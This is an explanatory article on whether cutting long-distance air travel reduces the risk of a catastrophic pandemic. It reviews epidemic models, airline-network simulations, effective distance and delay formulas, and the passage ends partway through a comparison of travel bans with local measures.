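# Pandemics, air travel and global catastrophic risk: does reducing long-distance travel help?

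## What the risk is and what reducing travel could mean

Reducing long-distance travel is one proposed way to lower the risk of a catastrophic pandemic. Travellers carry infections between populations, and an airliner can take an infected person to the far side of the world before symptoms appear. Some doctors and economists conclude that people should fly less even when there is no outbreak. Governments have mostly preferred temporary measures, such as flight bans and quarantine for arrivals, though a few islands have shut out almost everyone. People variously hope that these policies will delay the disease's arrival, reduce total infections, or make lasting damage to civilisation less likely.

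### Pandemics, catastrophes and extinction

Scientists have no agreed definition of a pandemic, according to the review *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention*. The usual starting point is the definition in the International Epidemiological Association's *Dictionary of Epidemiology*, quoted in *The effect of the definition of 'pandemic' on quantitative assessments*. It defines a pandemic as "an epidemic occurring worldwide, or over a very wide area" that crosses borders and usually affects many people. Severity is not a criterion, so the definition covers both the fairly mild influenza pandemic of 2009 and the Black Death.

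Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security use a narrower term, *global catastrophic biological risks*, for the events that matter most here. Their working definition, which Johnson (2024) quotes in *For the Good of the Globe*, is events leading to "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" that governments, international bodies and private firms could not control even by acting together. Natural pandemics, biological warfare and the release of an engineered pathogen can all meet this definition. In a 2018 talk, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, Crystal Watson of the same centre roughly defined them as anything on the scale of the 1918 influenza pandemic or above. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, loosely set the threshold at 100 million deaths. Infection need not cause all of these deaths directly. *No Place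 to Hide*, a 2026 paper on how regions would withstand global disasters, describes failing hospitals, missing workers, broken supply chains and then famine, which together could kill far more people than the disease.

Past pandemics give some sense of scale, though the older figures are rough. The Black Death crossed Europe between 1346 and 1353. Benedictow, in *The Black Death*, calculates that it killed 50 million people, or 60% of the continent's population. Other scholars' estimates are lower, such as the figure of about 39% for Western Europe by the economists Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, cited in an article from Asimov Press. Estimates of deaths from the 1918 influenza have risen from about 21.5 million in the 1920s to around 50 million, and possibly 100 million, in work from 2002, according to *Reviewing the History of Pandemic Influenza*. Conservative estimates put the deaths at 1.66%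 to 2.77% of the world's population, according to *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan* (Chandra, 2013).

COVID-19 killed a much smaller share. Countries reported 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths for 2020 to 2023, but the World Health Organization's *World Health Statistics 2026* puts excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number that past trends predict, at 22.1 million, or just under 0.3% of a world population of about eight billion. By Watson's test, COVID-19 falls short of a global catastrophe. A fixed number of deaths is a convenient threshold but a poor measure of what a disease does to a society. The Black Death in Europe would also fall short under the 100-million line, because the medieval population was so small.

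An *existential catastrophe* is a separate category. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) defines an existential risk as one that could bring a premature end to intelligent life originating on Earth, or drastically and permanently ruin its prospects. The word "premature" matters because, as Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will eventually die out anyway, at the latest in the heat death of the universe. The second part of Bostrom's definition covers outcomes that people survive, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation.

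A pandemic could therefore kill half of humanity without being an existential catastrophe, if the survivors rebuilt. Bostrom notes that the 1918 pandemic barely shows on a graph of world population. He also quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because humanity could still have a future if 1% survived. On this view, it matters a great deal whether travel policy affects the very worst pandemics, even if those are unlikely. Johnson cites expert estimates of up to 1 in 1,000 for the chance that an artificial pandemic causes human extinction within a century.

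### How an epidemic grows and when it stops

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible. If it is below 1, the outbreak dies out. The *generation time* is the average time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. R0 and the generation time together determine the *growth rate*, the daily exponential rate at which infections increase early in an outbreak.

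*Global Mobility and the Threat of Pandemics*, by the economists Clemens and Ginn (2020), uses an R0 of 1.5 and a generation time of 2.8 days, values typical of H1N1 influenza. In the standard epidemic model, which sorts people into susceptible, infectious and recovered, each infectious person then causes 1.5 / 2.8 = 0.54 new infections a day, and 1 / 2.8 = 0.36 of the infectious group recovers each day. The difference, 0.18, is the daily growth rate. Infections double in a little under four days, so 100 infections become about 15,000 in four weeks.

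Growth cannot go on like this, because the disease runs out of people to infect. *Final size* is the share of a population infected over the whole course of the epidemic. Writing it as F, the same model gives

ln(1 − F) = −R0 × F

and for an R0 of 1.5 the solution is about 0.58. The number of current infections peaks earlier, when a third of the population has caught the disease: each case would infect 1.5 people if all were susceptible, but only two thirds still are, so it infects one. The people who are ill at that moment keep infecting others, though, and the total climbs from 33% to 58% before the epidemic burns out.

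R0 is the only input to that equation, so the result does not depend on when the disease arrived or how many infected travellers brought it. This is a simplified model, which assumes that everyone mixes with everyone else and that there is no vaccine, treatment or change in behaviour. Still, it suggests why delaying a disease might not reduce the harm it does.

### How much the world flies

Airlines carried nearly five billion passengers in 2025, according to the *Annual Review 2026* of the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body. In mid-2026, IATA forecast 5.1 billion for the year in *Middle East Disruptions, High Fuel Prices Halve Airline Industry Profitability*. But demand fell by 0.3% in October 2026, the third monthly fall in a row, according to IATA's *Air Passenger Demand Falls 0.3% in October*.

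These totals count journeys, so a frequent flyer is counted many times, and most of the journeys are domestic. IATA's country statistics for 2025 list 109.7 million international passengers in business and first class, 5.5% of all international passengers, which implies a total of about two billion. The ten busiest airport pairs were all domestic. The busiest, between Seoul and the Korean holiday island of Jeju, carried 13.3 million passengers. A policy against long-distance travel would not affect most trips like these.

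The world's scheduled airlines, excluding those of the Soviet Union, flew 17.4 billion passenger-miles in 1950 and 237.4 billion in 1970, according to *World Air Travel Demand, 1950-1980*. Airlines first carried a billion passengers in a single year in 1987, Australian Aviation reported. In 2019, the last year before COVID-19, they carried 4.5 billion passengers and flew 8,686 billion passenger-kilometres, according to *The World of Air Transport in 2019* from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation. After converting miles to kilometres, that distance is roughly 310 times the 1950 figure. World population about tripled over the same period, so the average distance flown per person rose around a hundredfold.

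### The argument for flying less

Advocates of reducing long-distance travel begin with the speed of flights. A sea voyage used to outlast the incubation period, the time between infection and the first symptoms, so port officials could see that a ship carried disease and hold it offshore. Rodrigue, Luke and Osterholm, writing on transport and pandemics, point out that flights are now shorter than the incubation period. Almost any flight takes less than a day, while they put incubation at 2 to 7 days for influenza and 3 to 10 days for COVID-19. An infected passenger can land, go home and pass the virus on before feeling ill, and a new disease can reach many countries before any health authority knows that it exists. It may even spread faster between cities with major airports on different continents than from one of those cities into the surrounding area.

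Air links also affect where a disease spreads. Rodrigue and colleagues report that during the 2003 epidemic of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, cities with a direct air link to Hong Kong were 25 times more likely to record a case than cities without one, and no city two or more connections away recorded any. This suggests that air links influenced the spread, but cities with direct flights to Hong Kong are also large, busy and well equipped to diagnose an unfamiliar illness, which may explain some of the difference.

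For catastrophic risk, the important step is the last one, that no region escapes. A region still free of the disease can keep its farms, factories and laboratories running and send help to others. In the worst case, its people would rebuild. If the disease reaches every region within the same few months, none can help the others. On this argument, fewer flights would restore some of the protection that distance once gave.

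*Covid-19 and a return to international travel*, a 2021 opinion piece in The BMJ by two virologists and a public health specialist (Banatvala, Muir and Rao), called aviation "a major vector" of infection. It pointed to the Alpha, Beta, Gamma and Delta variants of the COVID-19 virus, each of which had spread quickly from the country that first identified it. It concluded that countries should not yet reopen to large numbers of travellers, and that nobody should plan for more air travel in future than before the pandemic.

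Their reasons for the first conclusion were mostly about infection, and would no longer apply once a worldwide vaccination programme had succeeded. The second rests largely on climate change. Aviation produces only about 2.5% of global emissions but is among the hardest industries to decarbonise, and they wanted governments to restrain demand and stop airport expansion. They did not estimate how much a given cut in flying would reduce pandemic risk. Banatvala declared an interest as health adviser to Stansted Airport Watch, which campaigns against the airport's growth. Airlines have since carried more passengers than in 2019.

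The economist Hans-Joachim Voth reached a similar conclusion by weighing the costs and benefits of mobility. In a 2020 passage that Clemens and Ginn quote, Voth wrote that "severe restrictions may well be desirable and justifiable", even if they end half a century of ever-rising mobility.

A pandemic can be global and terrible without aircraft. The 1918 influenza spread around the world by ship and train, before passenger air travel was common, and killed a far larger share of humanity than COVID-19 did. But the viruses and the medicine differed so much that this comparison cannot settle whether flying adds to the danger.

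### Three policies and three outcomes

"Less travel" can mean at least three things. A *permanent reduction* is a lasting cut in ordinary travel that takes effect before any outbreak, for example through ticket taxes or limits on airport capacity. Clemens and Ginn compare it to a speed limit, which applies every day and not only when a crash is near, but they then question the comparison. An *emergency restriction* is a temporary ban or limit that a government imposes after someone detects an outbreak. *Near-complete isolation* stops almost all arrivals and holds the few exceptions in border quarantine until they can no longer be carrying the infection.

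Halving today's international air travel would leave about a billion passengers a year, or 2.7 million a day. A 99% cut would still leave some 55,000 a day, about a fiftieth as many.

A policy may change the *arrival date* of a disease in a country, the *final size* of the epidemic there, or the *chance of a global catastrophe*. Evidence about one of these often tells us little about another. A later arrival doesn't change the final size unless something useful happens in the time gained, such as doctors learning to treat the disease, a vaccine becoming available, or hospitals preparing. Rodrigue and colleagues stress the danger of fast transport, but they also write that restrictions, while slowing the spread and giving people time to prepare, may not lower the total number of infections. A study that finds a three-week delay therefore doesn't show that the delay saves lives, which depends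 on what people could do in those three weeks.

Results for one policy also don't transfer easily to another. Emergency restrictions begin late, when infected travellers may already have left, whereas a permanent reduction would be in place before anyone knew about the outbreak. The failure of a flight ban is therefore weak evidence against flying less in general. But emergencies also permit much deeper cuts. By April 2020 air passenger activity had fallen by 90 to 95% in most European and North American markets, according to Rodrigue and colleagues, and voters seem unlikely to accept anything close to that permanently. Even if a cut on that scale helped, cutting holiday flights by a tenth might not help a tenth as much. Isolation that keeps the disease out entirely prevents an epidemic, whereas letting in even a few infected people may lead to a full one.

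The step from final size to catastrophe is the least certain. The pandemics with good records killed at most a few per cent of the world's population, and governments survived them. Whether a much deadlier disease would make societies collapse depends on factors that total infections don't measure, such as whether essential staff keep coming to work and whether every region is hit at once. Reducing travel might leave total infections unchanged but still stagger the epidemics enough for one region to help another. It might also work against an ordinary influenza but fail against a deliberate attack. In Clade X, a fictional exercise that Watson's centre ran with former US officials in 2018, attackers release an engineered virus in several parts of the world, and more than 150 million people die within about 18 months. Fewer flights could have slowed the spread after those releases, but the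 regions where the virus was released would have had their first cases even if no infected passengers had arrived.

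## How an outbreak spreads through the airline network

A natural outbreak usually begins in one place and reaches other continents when somebody carries it there. While there are few cases, luck plays a large part in whether an infected person flies and whether anyone at the destination catches the disease and passes it on.

### The first infected passenger

Suppose the influenza described above, with an R0 of 1.5 and a growth rate of 0.18 a day, appears in a city where 0.28% of people fly out each day. Suppose too that infected people fly as often as everyone else, which is plausible until they feel ill. *The Hidden Geometry of Complex, Network-Driven Contagion Phenomena* (Brockmann and Helbing, 2013) used the same 0.28% rate in a simulation of world air traffic.

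The expected number of infected passengers then reaches one after a little over three weeks. By then about 65 people are infectious and about 190 have caught the disease, few enough for doctors to miss among ordinary respiratory illnesses. Two weeks later about twelve infected passengers have left the city, half of them in the last four days. At first, the number of infected passengers grows as fast as the epidemic, so a health authority that takes a week or two to recognise a new disease misses most of them.

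### Whether an arrival takes hold

An importation may come to nothing. The traveller may recover without infecting anyone, or may infect one person who infects nobody else. In the standard model, an infectious person recovers before infecting anyone with probability 1/(1 + R0), and otherwise infects somebody first. There are then two infectious people, and the outbreak dies out only if both of their chains of infection do. If q is the probability that the chain from one person dies out,

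q = 1/(1 + R0) + R0/(1 + R0) × q²

When R0 is above 1, the relevant solution is q = 1/R0, the probability that the chain of infections from one importation dies out. One importation therefore starts sustained spread with probability 1 − 1/R0, or one in three for an R0 of 1.5. With n separate importations the probability is 1 − (1/R0)ⁿ, because the city avoids sustained spread only if every chain dies out. At the same R0 of 1.5, six importations raise the probability to 91%.

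*Superspreading*, in which a few people cause most of the infections, lowers these odds. Epidemiologists measure it with a dispersion parameter, k, and a lower k means more variation between people. When k is small, it is roughly the share of infected people who cause 80% of new infections, according to *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants*, which puts k at about 0.1 for the original COVID-19 virus and 0.16 for SARS. The standard model corresponds to a k of 1. For other values, q solves

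q = (1 + R0 × (1 − q)/k)^(−k)

R0 is 2.6 throughout the table, so that only the variation changes. *Stochasticity and heterogeneity in the transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2* (2020) uses this value for a SARS-like disease.

| Variation between people | Chance that one importation takes hold | Importations needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally infectious (k infinite) | 90% | 1 |
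| Standard model (k = 1) | 62% | 3 |
| As in SARS (k = 0.16) | 21% | 10 |
| As in early COVID-19 (k = 0.1) | 14% | 15 |

The average is the same in every row, but with a low k most infected people infect nobody, so a random infected traveller probably won't infect anyone either. *The role of super-spreaders in modeling of SARS-CoV-2* (2022) simulated a city of a million people and found that superspreading made an outbreak more likely to die out early but hardly changed the course of a major one.

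More detailed models give similar odds. Arino, Djuikem and Hurford (2026), in *Introduced cases, spread of infection in a community and travel control measures*, simulated arrivals who were infected but not yet infectious. With an R0 of 2 in the receiving community, one such arrival started an outbreak in about 33% of runs, compared with 50% under the simple formula, and six did so in about 90%. The figure for one arrival is probably lower than the formula's because some people in the simulation learn that they are infected and take precautions, so infectiousness varies more than in the standard model.

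Arino and colleagues also found that the effect of importations on total infections depends on the local reproduction number. If it is above 1 and the epidemic takes hold, importations barely affect the epidemic's final size, as in the simpler model above. If local measures keep it below 1, total infections rise in proportion to importations. At 0.8, for example, each infected traveller leads to an average of five cases, including their own. Fewer arrivals can therefore mean proportionally fewer infections, but only where local spread is already under control.

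### Simulating the whole network

Researchers follow an outbreak through hundreds of cities using a *metapopulation model*, which simulates the epidemic in each city separately and links the cities by the travellers who move between them. Rvachev and Longini (1985), in *A mathematical model for the global spread of influenza*, built the first global one, extending nearly 20 years of Soviet work on influenza in the USSR and Bulgaria. Their model covered 52 cities and used each city's population, the average number of daily air passengers between each pair of cities, and disease parameters that they estimated from the first weeks of the 1968 influenza pandemic in Hong Kong.

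*Assessing the impact of airline travel on the geographic spread of pandemic influenza* (Grais, Ellis and Glass, 2003) describes a model that forecasts daily cases in each city. For each day, the model calculates a city's new infections by multiplying the number of susceptible people by the number of infectious people and a contact rate, then dividing by the population. It then moves travellers between cities in proportion to the passenger figures, assuming that infectious people stay at home while those still incubating the disease fly as usual. Finally, it advances every infected person by one day towards infectiousness or recovery.

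Grais and colleagues then reran their simulation of the 1968 pandemic with the passenger numbers and city populations of 2000. The pandemic reached northern cities an average of 111 days earlier. Sydney, the 48th city to report cases in the 1968 version, was now among the first. Total reported cases were about 1.9 times as high, but the populations of the 52 cities had grown by a factor of about 1.8, which could explain nearly all of the increase. The higher total is therefore weak evidence that more flying causes more infections.

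These early models had no randomness, so a fraction of an infected person could arrive in a city and start an epidemic there. Hufnagel, Brockmann and Geisel (2004), in *Forecast and control of epidemics in a globalized world*, treated every infection, recovery and flight as random, and used traffic among the 500 largest airports. They placed one SARS case in Hong Kong, ran the model 1,000 times and compared the results after 90 days with World Health Organization counts. The runs averaged 66 cases in the United States, against 67 counted, and 137 in Singapore, against 206. The model was clearly wrong for Canada, where it gave 42 cases against 140 counted, and for Japan, where it gave 60 against none confirmed.

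This tested only how well the model divided exported cases among countries, not how well it predicted their total, because Hufnagel and colleagues had set the overall travel rate using the actual ratio of cases inside and outside Hong Kong.

In *Prediction and predictability of global epidemics* (2006), Colizza, Barrat and colleagues expanded the network to 3,100 airports and 17,182 routes, about 99% of world traffic. They estimated passenger numbers from the seats on each route, assuming that about 70% were full. If a route carries w passengers a day out of a city of N people, each resident has a w/N chance of taking it that day, and the simulation draws the actual number of travellers at random. Many runs from the same starting point give a probability of infection for each city and a range of possible case numbers.

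The same group tried this approach on SARS in *Predictability and epidemic pathways in global outbreaks of infectious diseases* (Colizza, Barrat and colleagues, 2008). They fitted the disease parameters to Hong Kong's outbreak and classed a country as at risk if it had cases in more than 20% of simulation runs. The model did well for such a simple picture of human movement. It flagged 33 countries, 23 of which had cases, and missed only five of the 28 infected countries. Overall, it classified 205 of 220 countries correctly, but this is less informative because a forecast of no cases anywhere would have been right about 192 of them.

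Many of these models simplify travel by not tracking where travellers live. A Londoner who flies to New York is then treated as a New Yorker, with the same chance of flying anywhere as the other residents. Zunker, Schmieding and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient numerical computation of traveler states in explicit mobility-based metapopulation models* that models which do track homes can predict substantially different outbreak sizes. Those models also need a lot of computation, because they have separate equations for every pair of home and current location. The paper's new method gives the same results as the usual calculation and is up to 76 times faster, which makes it easier to track homes in large networks.

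### Effective distance

Simulations can forecast arrival times, but it is hard to see from thousands of routes why one city catches a disease before another. Kilometres are little help. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, distance from Mexico explained only about 4% of the variation in arrival dates across 140 countries. Brockmann and Helbing proposed an *effective distance*, computed from passenger flows. If P is the share of passengers leaving airport A who go to airport B, the effective length of that leg is

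d = 1 − ln P

The effective distance between two airports is the length of the shortest route between them, including routes with connections. The larger the share of passengers who take a flight, the shorter its length in this measure. The probabilities of successive flights multiply, so the measure uses their logarithms, which add as distances should.

Suppose 90% of the passengers leaving airport A fly to airport B and 10% fly to airport C. Half of the passengers leaving B fly to C.

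- A to B: 1 − ln 0.9 = 1.11
- A to C, direct: 1 − ln 0.1 = 3.30
- B to C: 1 − ln 0.5 = 1.69
- A to C through B: 1.11 + 1.69 = 2.80

The route through B is shorter, so an outbreak at A will probably reach C that way even though there is a direct flight. Distances can also differ by direction. If 80% of passengers leaving C fly to A, the distance from C to A is only 1.22. This difference is typical of small airports, which send most of their passengers to a hub that sends only a small share of its own to any one of them.

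Measured this way, an outbreak spreads outwards from its source like a ripple, at a roughly constant speed:

arrival time = effective distance / effective speed

The speed of spread depends on the disease and on how much people travel overall, while the distances between cities in the network depend only on how passengers divide among routes. If one city is twice as far from the source as another, the disease should take twice as long to reach it, whatever the disease's R0. Cutting travel by the same percentage on every route would leave these distances unchanged, so it could delay arrivals only by lowering the speed.

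In a simulated pandemic starting in Hong Kong, effective distance explained 97% of the variation in arrival times, while distance in kilometres explained 34%. For the real epidemics of SARS and 2009 influenza, Brockmann and Helbing report a clear linear relationship between effective distance and the date of a country's first case, but with more scatter, and they give no comparable percentage.

They also ran a more demanding test, using the method in reverse to find an outbreak's source. They treated each country in turn as the possible source and measured how well effective distances from it matched the real arrival dates. The best match was Mexico for the 2009 influenza and China for SARS, both correct. A variant that uses a single snapshot of the epidemic still identified Mexico well into the 2009 pandemic, but by week 29 it identified the United States instead. *The Big Bang of an epidemic*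 (2025) extends this kind of search to the date an outbreak began.

An infection can take many routes, so a city with many moderately long routes to the source may catch the disease sooner than its shortest route suggests. *Effective Distances for Epidemics Spreading on Complex Networks* (2016) found that using only the shortest route substantially overestimates arrival times and that counting all routes gives better estimates. The straight-line relationship seems robust, at least in simulations. *Networked Infectiousness* (2025) reproduced it for an outbreak starting in Beirut, which took about 400 days to cover the network.

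Researchers have since applied effective distance to newer diseases. *Travel restrictions and SARS-CoV-2 transmission* measured distances from Wuhan, and *Impact of airline network on the global importation risk of mpox, 2022* from London's Heathrow airport. *Airline transportation and arrival time of international disease spread* uses flight schedules for 1,312 airports to examine how effective distance relates to COVID-19's arrival in different countries. COVID-19 is a harder test than a simulation because a country's first confirmed case may come weeks after its first infection, and because governments cut flights while the virus spread, which changed the passenger shares used to calculate the distances. Variants arrive in populations that already have some immunity, and the amount differs between countries, so a variant may reach two countries at the same effective distance at different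 times.

### What hubs do

Air traffic is spread very unevenly across airports. In the 2002 data that Colizza and colleagues used, an airport with twice as many routes as another handled about 2.8 times as many passengers. An airport with four times the traffic of another served a city only about twice as large, so the busiest airports have far more passengers per resident. Many of these passengers are only changing planes, but an outbreak in a hub city can still spread along more routes and through more travelers.

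In the SARS simulations, Hong Kong was the most likely direct source of infection for almost every country that caught the disease, with probabilities from 32% for Italy to 99% for Taiwan. Western Europe and North America had outbreaks in most runs despite their distance from Hong Kong.

Parts of the spread are predictable because the disease will almost certainly travel along busy routes eventually, while quiet routes rarely matter. But hubs have many routes of similar size, and which of them carries an infected passenger first is a matter of chance. When Colizza and colleagues simulated outbreaks starting at hubs, the overlap between two runs at first fell to 50–60%, where 100% means the outbreaks were identical. Outbreaks that started in poorly connected cities were more alike because the disease had fewer routes out.

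Hubs could also be efficient places to intervene. Hufnagel and colleagues calculated how much of the population would need vaccination to stop an outbreak that starts with one infected person in a random city who makes two trips. The average was about 75%. Isolating the largest 2% of cities halved that figure, while closing routes had the same effect only once the busiest 27.5% were closed. But isolating 2% of cities means cutting off places like London and New York, and the calculation assumes that governments act before the disease has travelled further.

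The unevenness of the network also affects how likely a pandemic is to hit every region at once. Colizza and colleagues compared the real network with an invented one whose connections were random and whose cities and passenger flows were all the same size. In the invented network, every city had infections at the same time for a long period. This never happened in the real network, because the epidemic ended in some cities before it reached others. That is mildly reassuring, but most of humanity could still face the disease within the same few months, because the comparison counted cities regardless of their population.

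### Travellers who feel well

People who feel ill often stay at home, and airlines or border officials may stop those who try to travel. The longer infected people feel well, the more likely they are to fly. At the travel rate in the example above, about 6 in every 1,000 infected people would fly out during a two-day incubation period and about 28 during a ten-day one. People who never develop symptoms can fly throughout their infection.

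A long incubation period slows an epidemic's growth at the source if people can't infect others until it ends, because it lengthens the generation time. The worst case for the rest of the world is a disease that people can pass on while they feel well, because the epidemic grows quickly and its carriers keep travelling. The SARS model instead assumed that people became infectious only when they fell ill and that hospital patients did not fly.

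Testing passengers before departure may not prevent an outbreak at their destination. Arino and colleagues simulated a test that detects infectious people but misses those infected too recently. Even when the test caught every infectious traveller, it made almost no difference to the share of people infected in the receiving community, because travellers with recent infections kept arriving and the disease then spread locally. This result applies when the local reproduction number is above 1 and would not hold for a test that also detects recent infections.

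### Infection on board

Air travel can spread an outbreak even if nobody catches the infection on the plane. An infected passenger can fly from Hong Kong to Toronto, infect nobody on the way and still start an epidemic in Canada. *Diffusion of a Pandemic through a Global Transportation Network* also describes passengers infecting others in aircraft and terminals, which adds to the number of infected people who arrive. Grais and colleagues left infection on the plane out of their model.

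Leaving out infections that happen during flights probably makes little difference to estimates of when a disease reaches a new country. If every infected passenger infected one other person on board, the number of infected arrivals would double. In the influenza example, this has the same effect as the source outbreak starting about four days earlier. Masks and better ventilation can protect other passengers, but people infected before boarding will still bring the disease with them.

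## How much delay a cut in travel buys, and how deep a cut would stop spread

Doubling the number of infected arrivals brings a country's epidemic forward by one doubling time of the outbreak abroad, so halving the number delays the epidemic by the same amount. For the influenza in the earlier examples, that is a little under four days. The same reasoning gives the delay from a cut of any size.

### The delay formula

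Suppose infections abroad grow at a daily rate b, so that they multiply by e^(bt) in t days, and that M people a day travel from there to some country. If infected people travel as often as everyone else, the number of infected arrivals per day is proportional to M × e^(bt). Now let the country cut travel by a fraction q. Infected arrivals still reach any given level, but only once growth abroad has made up for the missing travellers. The extra wait, Δ, satisfies

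(1 − q) × e^(bΔ) = 1

and therefore

Δ = −ln(1 − q)/b

Clemens and Ginn derive this from a model in which infected travellers arrive at random, at a rate that rises as the epidemic abroad grows. They note that Scalia Tomba and Wallinga reached a similar result for the median arrival time in 2008.

Each halving of travel delays spread by one doubling time, so a 75% cut delays it by two. The table gives the delay in days for three growth rates, calculated from R0 values of 1.3, 1.5 and 1.7 and a generation time of 2.8 days. These R0 values span the middle half of the published estimates for H1N1 influenza that Clemens and Ginn use.

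| Cut in travel | Slower (b = 0.11) | Middle (b = 0.18) | Faster (b = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.3 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 20.9 | 12.8 | 9.2 |
| 99% | 41.9 | 25.6 | 18.4 |
| 99.9% | 62.8 | 38.4 | 27.6 |

A faster pathogen already leaves less time to respond, and the same cut in travel delays it by fewer days. If a disease doubled only once a month, halving travel would delay its spread by a month, and a 99% cut would delay it by more than six months.

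Clemens and Ginn also estimate the arrival date itself. They place it roughly where the daily chance of receiving at least one infected traveller reaches 20%, which gives

arrival time = [ln(0.2 × P) − ln M]/b

where P is the population abroad and the count starts from the first infection there. In their data for 2008, the median country received about 4,600 international travellers a day, including its own returning residents, and China about 445,000. With seven billion people abroad and a b of 0.18, the disease reaches the median country after about 70 days and China after about 45. Nearly a hundred times as much travel makes a difference of less than four weeks.

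Many infected arrivals infect nobody, but this doesn't change how long a cut in travel delays an epidemic. If one in three starts an outbreak, a country has to receive three on average before its epidemic begins, which adds about six days whether or not it has cut travel. The delay from an intervention depends on the proportional fall in infected arrivals, so screening that turned back half of them would delay the epidemic by 3.9 days, as halving travel would.

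The formula describes a single border. If every country cut travel, a disease that had to pass through other cities would be delayed on each leg of its route. Halving travel worldwide would delay it by roughly 12 days on a route with three legs. A country that cuts travel only from the source gains less time, because infected people soon arrive from elsewhere. *The Waiting Time for Inter-Country Spread of Pandemic Influenza* models one infected region and one country at risk, so it limits its conclusions mostly to the early stage of a pandemic, before several countries have outbreaks.

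The cut must also be in place before the first successful importation, or it cannot delay it. The formula assumes exponential growth. If an outbreak grows more slowly than exponentially, as some Ebola outbreaks have, the same cut gives a longer delay.

### Why the arrival date drops out of the total

The final-size equation can also take the form

F = 1 − exp(−R0 × F)

which makes it easier to see why timing doesn't matter. Take one person in a population of N. Over the whole epidemic, F × N people catch the disease, and each has enough contact with others to infect R0 of them if all are susceptible. If those contacts fall on people at random, the average person receives R0 × F of them. The chance of receiving none is exp(−R0 × F), and the people who receive none are the share 1 − F who escape infection. The calculation adds up all the exposure over the course of the epidemic, so it makes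 no difference whether the epidemic begins in March or in May.

The number of imported cases also has little effect on total infections, provided the epidemic takes hold. In a city of a million people with an R0 of 1.5, starting with 1,000 infected arrivals instead of one adds about 1,100 infections, including the arrivals, to a total of about 583,000. Clemens and Ginn conclude that if a country stops all travel when the disease arrives, the amount of travel before the pandemic should have no effect on total infections. They tested this prediction on four influenza pandemics.

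The equation tends to overestimate the total. *Modeling, Inference, and Prediction in Mobility-Based Compartmental Models for Epidemiology* (2024) attributes this to differences in how much people move around, which the standard model ignores. The most mobile people tend to catch the disease early and become immune, and it spreads less easily among the less mobile people who remain. This lowers the total, but the total still doesn't depend on when the disease arrives, as long as behaviour and the available medicine stay the same.

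### When delay or travel does change the total

In a real pandemic, medicine and behaviour do change. If a country uses the extra time to bring R0 down from 1.5 to 1.3, total infections fall from 58% to 42% of the population. Clemens and Ginn add that delay helps in this way only if the improvement depends on how long the disease has existed anywhere in the world. If a country starts to prepare only when it finds its own first cases, a later arrival simply delays its preparations.

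A delay of a few days can help a lot if it comes at the right time. Suppose a country can vaccinate 1% of its people a day, starting on the day the disease would have arrived, with a vaccine that fully prevents infection. Halving travel delays the disease by 3.9 days, so 3.9% of people are immune when it arrives. For an R0 of 1.5, this reduces total infections from 58% to 52% of the population, not counting the effect of later doses. If the vaccine is still a year away, the same delay doesn't reduce infections this way. Treatment that improves during the delay could also reduce deaths, even if it prevents no infections.

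Less travel might also weaken the response. Travellers carry knowledge and supplies as well as infections, and Clemens and Ginn point out that permanently lower travel could leave a country less able to reduce R0. Their theory alone therefore doesn't show whether the net effect would be more or fewer total infections.

The total can also change if people keep travelling during the pandemic between places with different values of R0. Let p be the share of people in a country who are recently arrived travellers, and F* the final size abroad. Clemens and Ginn's equation becomes

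F = 1 − exp(−R0 × [(1 − p) × F + p × F*])

If the final size is the same in both places, p drops out and travel makes no difference. Travel increases infections at home if the epidemic is worse abroad, and reduces them if it is milder there, because contact with visitors then replaces some contact with more heavily infected neighbours.

Recent arrivals made up about 1.5% of the population in the median country in 2008. With an R0 of 1.5 abroad, that much continued travel has these effects:

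- With an R0 of 1.3 at home, total infections rise from 42% of the population to 43%.
- With an R0 of 1.1 at home, they rise from 18% to 22%.
- With a reproduction number of 0.8 at home, they rise from almost nothing to about 3%.

In a country of five million, the last of these means about 150,000 infections, almost none of which would have occurred if the border had been closed. As in the simulations by Arino and colleagues, travel matters most where the disease is under control. Few people there become immune, so simple linear equations like those in *Global Spread of Infectious Diseases* are a reasonable approximation. The equations overestimate uncontrolled epidemics because, in them, the supply of susceptible people never runs out.

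*Modelling Aotearoa New Zealand's COVID-19 protection framework* found the same pattern in a detailed simulation. When the policy tolerated some local spread, the number of infected arrivals had little effect on how long the country spent under strict rules, because local cases far outnumbered them. The number of infected arrivals had a significant effect when the policy aimed to keep infections very low, or when the simulation began with no local cases.

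In *Globalization and Pandemics*, Antràs, Redding and Rossi-Hansberg (2023) model travel as a by-product of trade. In their model, infections raise prices in badly affected countries, so people travel there less, and some of the cut in travel happens without any government policy. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that whether a global pandemic breaks out depends critically on the country where the disease spreads most at home. Deeper economic integration could either widen or narrow the range of conditions under which a pandemic occurs.

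A travel ban can even increase the total number of infected people. In the model in *Impact of Travel Between Patches*, stopping infected people from leaving a high-prevalence region could free the low-prevalence region of the disease. But for some parameter values, the high-prevalence region alone then had more infected people than the two regions combined had without the ban, because people who would have left stayed where the disease spreads more easily. Even so, the ban might lower the risk of collapse by keeping one region healthy.

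### A travel ban against local measures

Borgs, Huang and Zhao (2025), in *Travel Bans vs. Other Disease Mitigation Measures*, compare an emergency travel ban with measures that reduce local spread, and prove what each achieves in a model of two communities of n people each. Within a community, every pair of people has the same small chance of being in contact. People leave to visit the other community at a rate proportional to n^(−a), where a is between 0 and 1, and come home after a stay about as long as the infectious period. Travel is therefore rare, but in a large population it is still frequent enough to carry the disease across.

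The epidemic begins with one infected person in the first community. Borgs and colleagues call an outbreak noticeable once it has infected some small fixed share of a community, such as 1%. If the epidemic doesn't die out early, and n is very large, its timing is approximately:

- The first infection reaches the second community at a × ln(n)/b.
- The outbreak becomes noticeable in the first community at ln(n)/b.
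- The outbreak becomes noticeable in the second community at (1 + a) × ln(n)/b.

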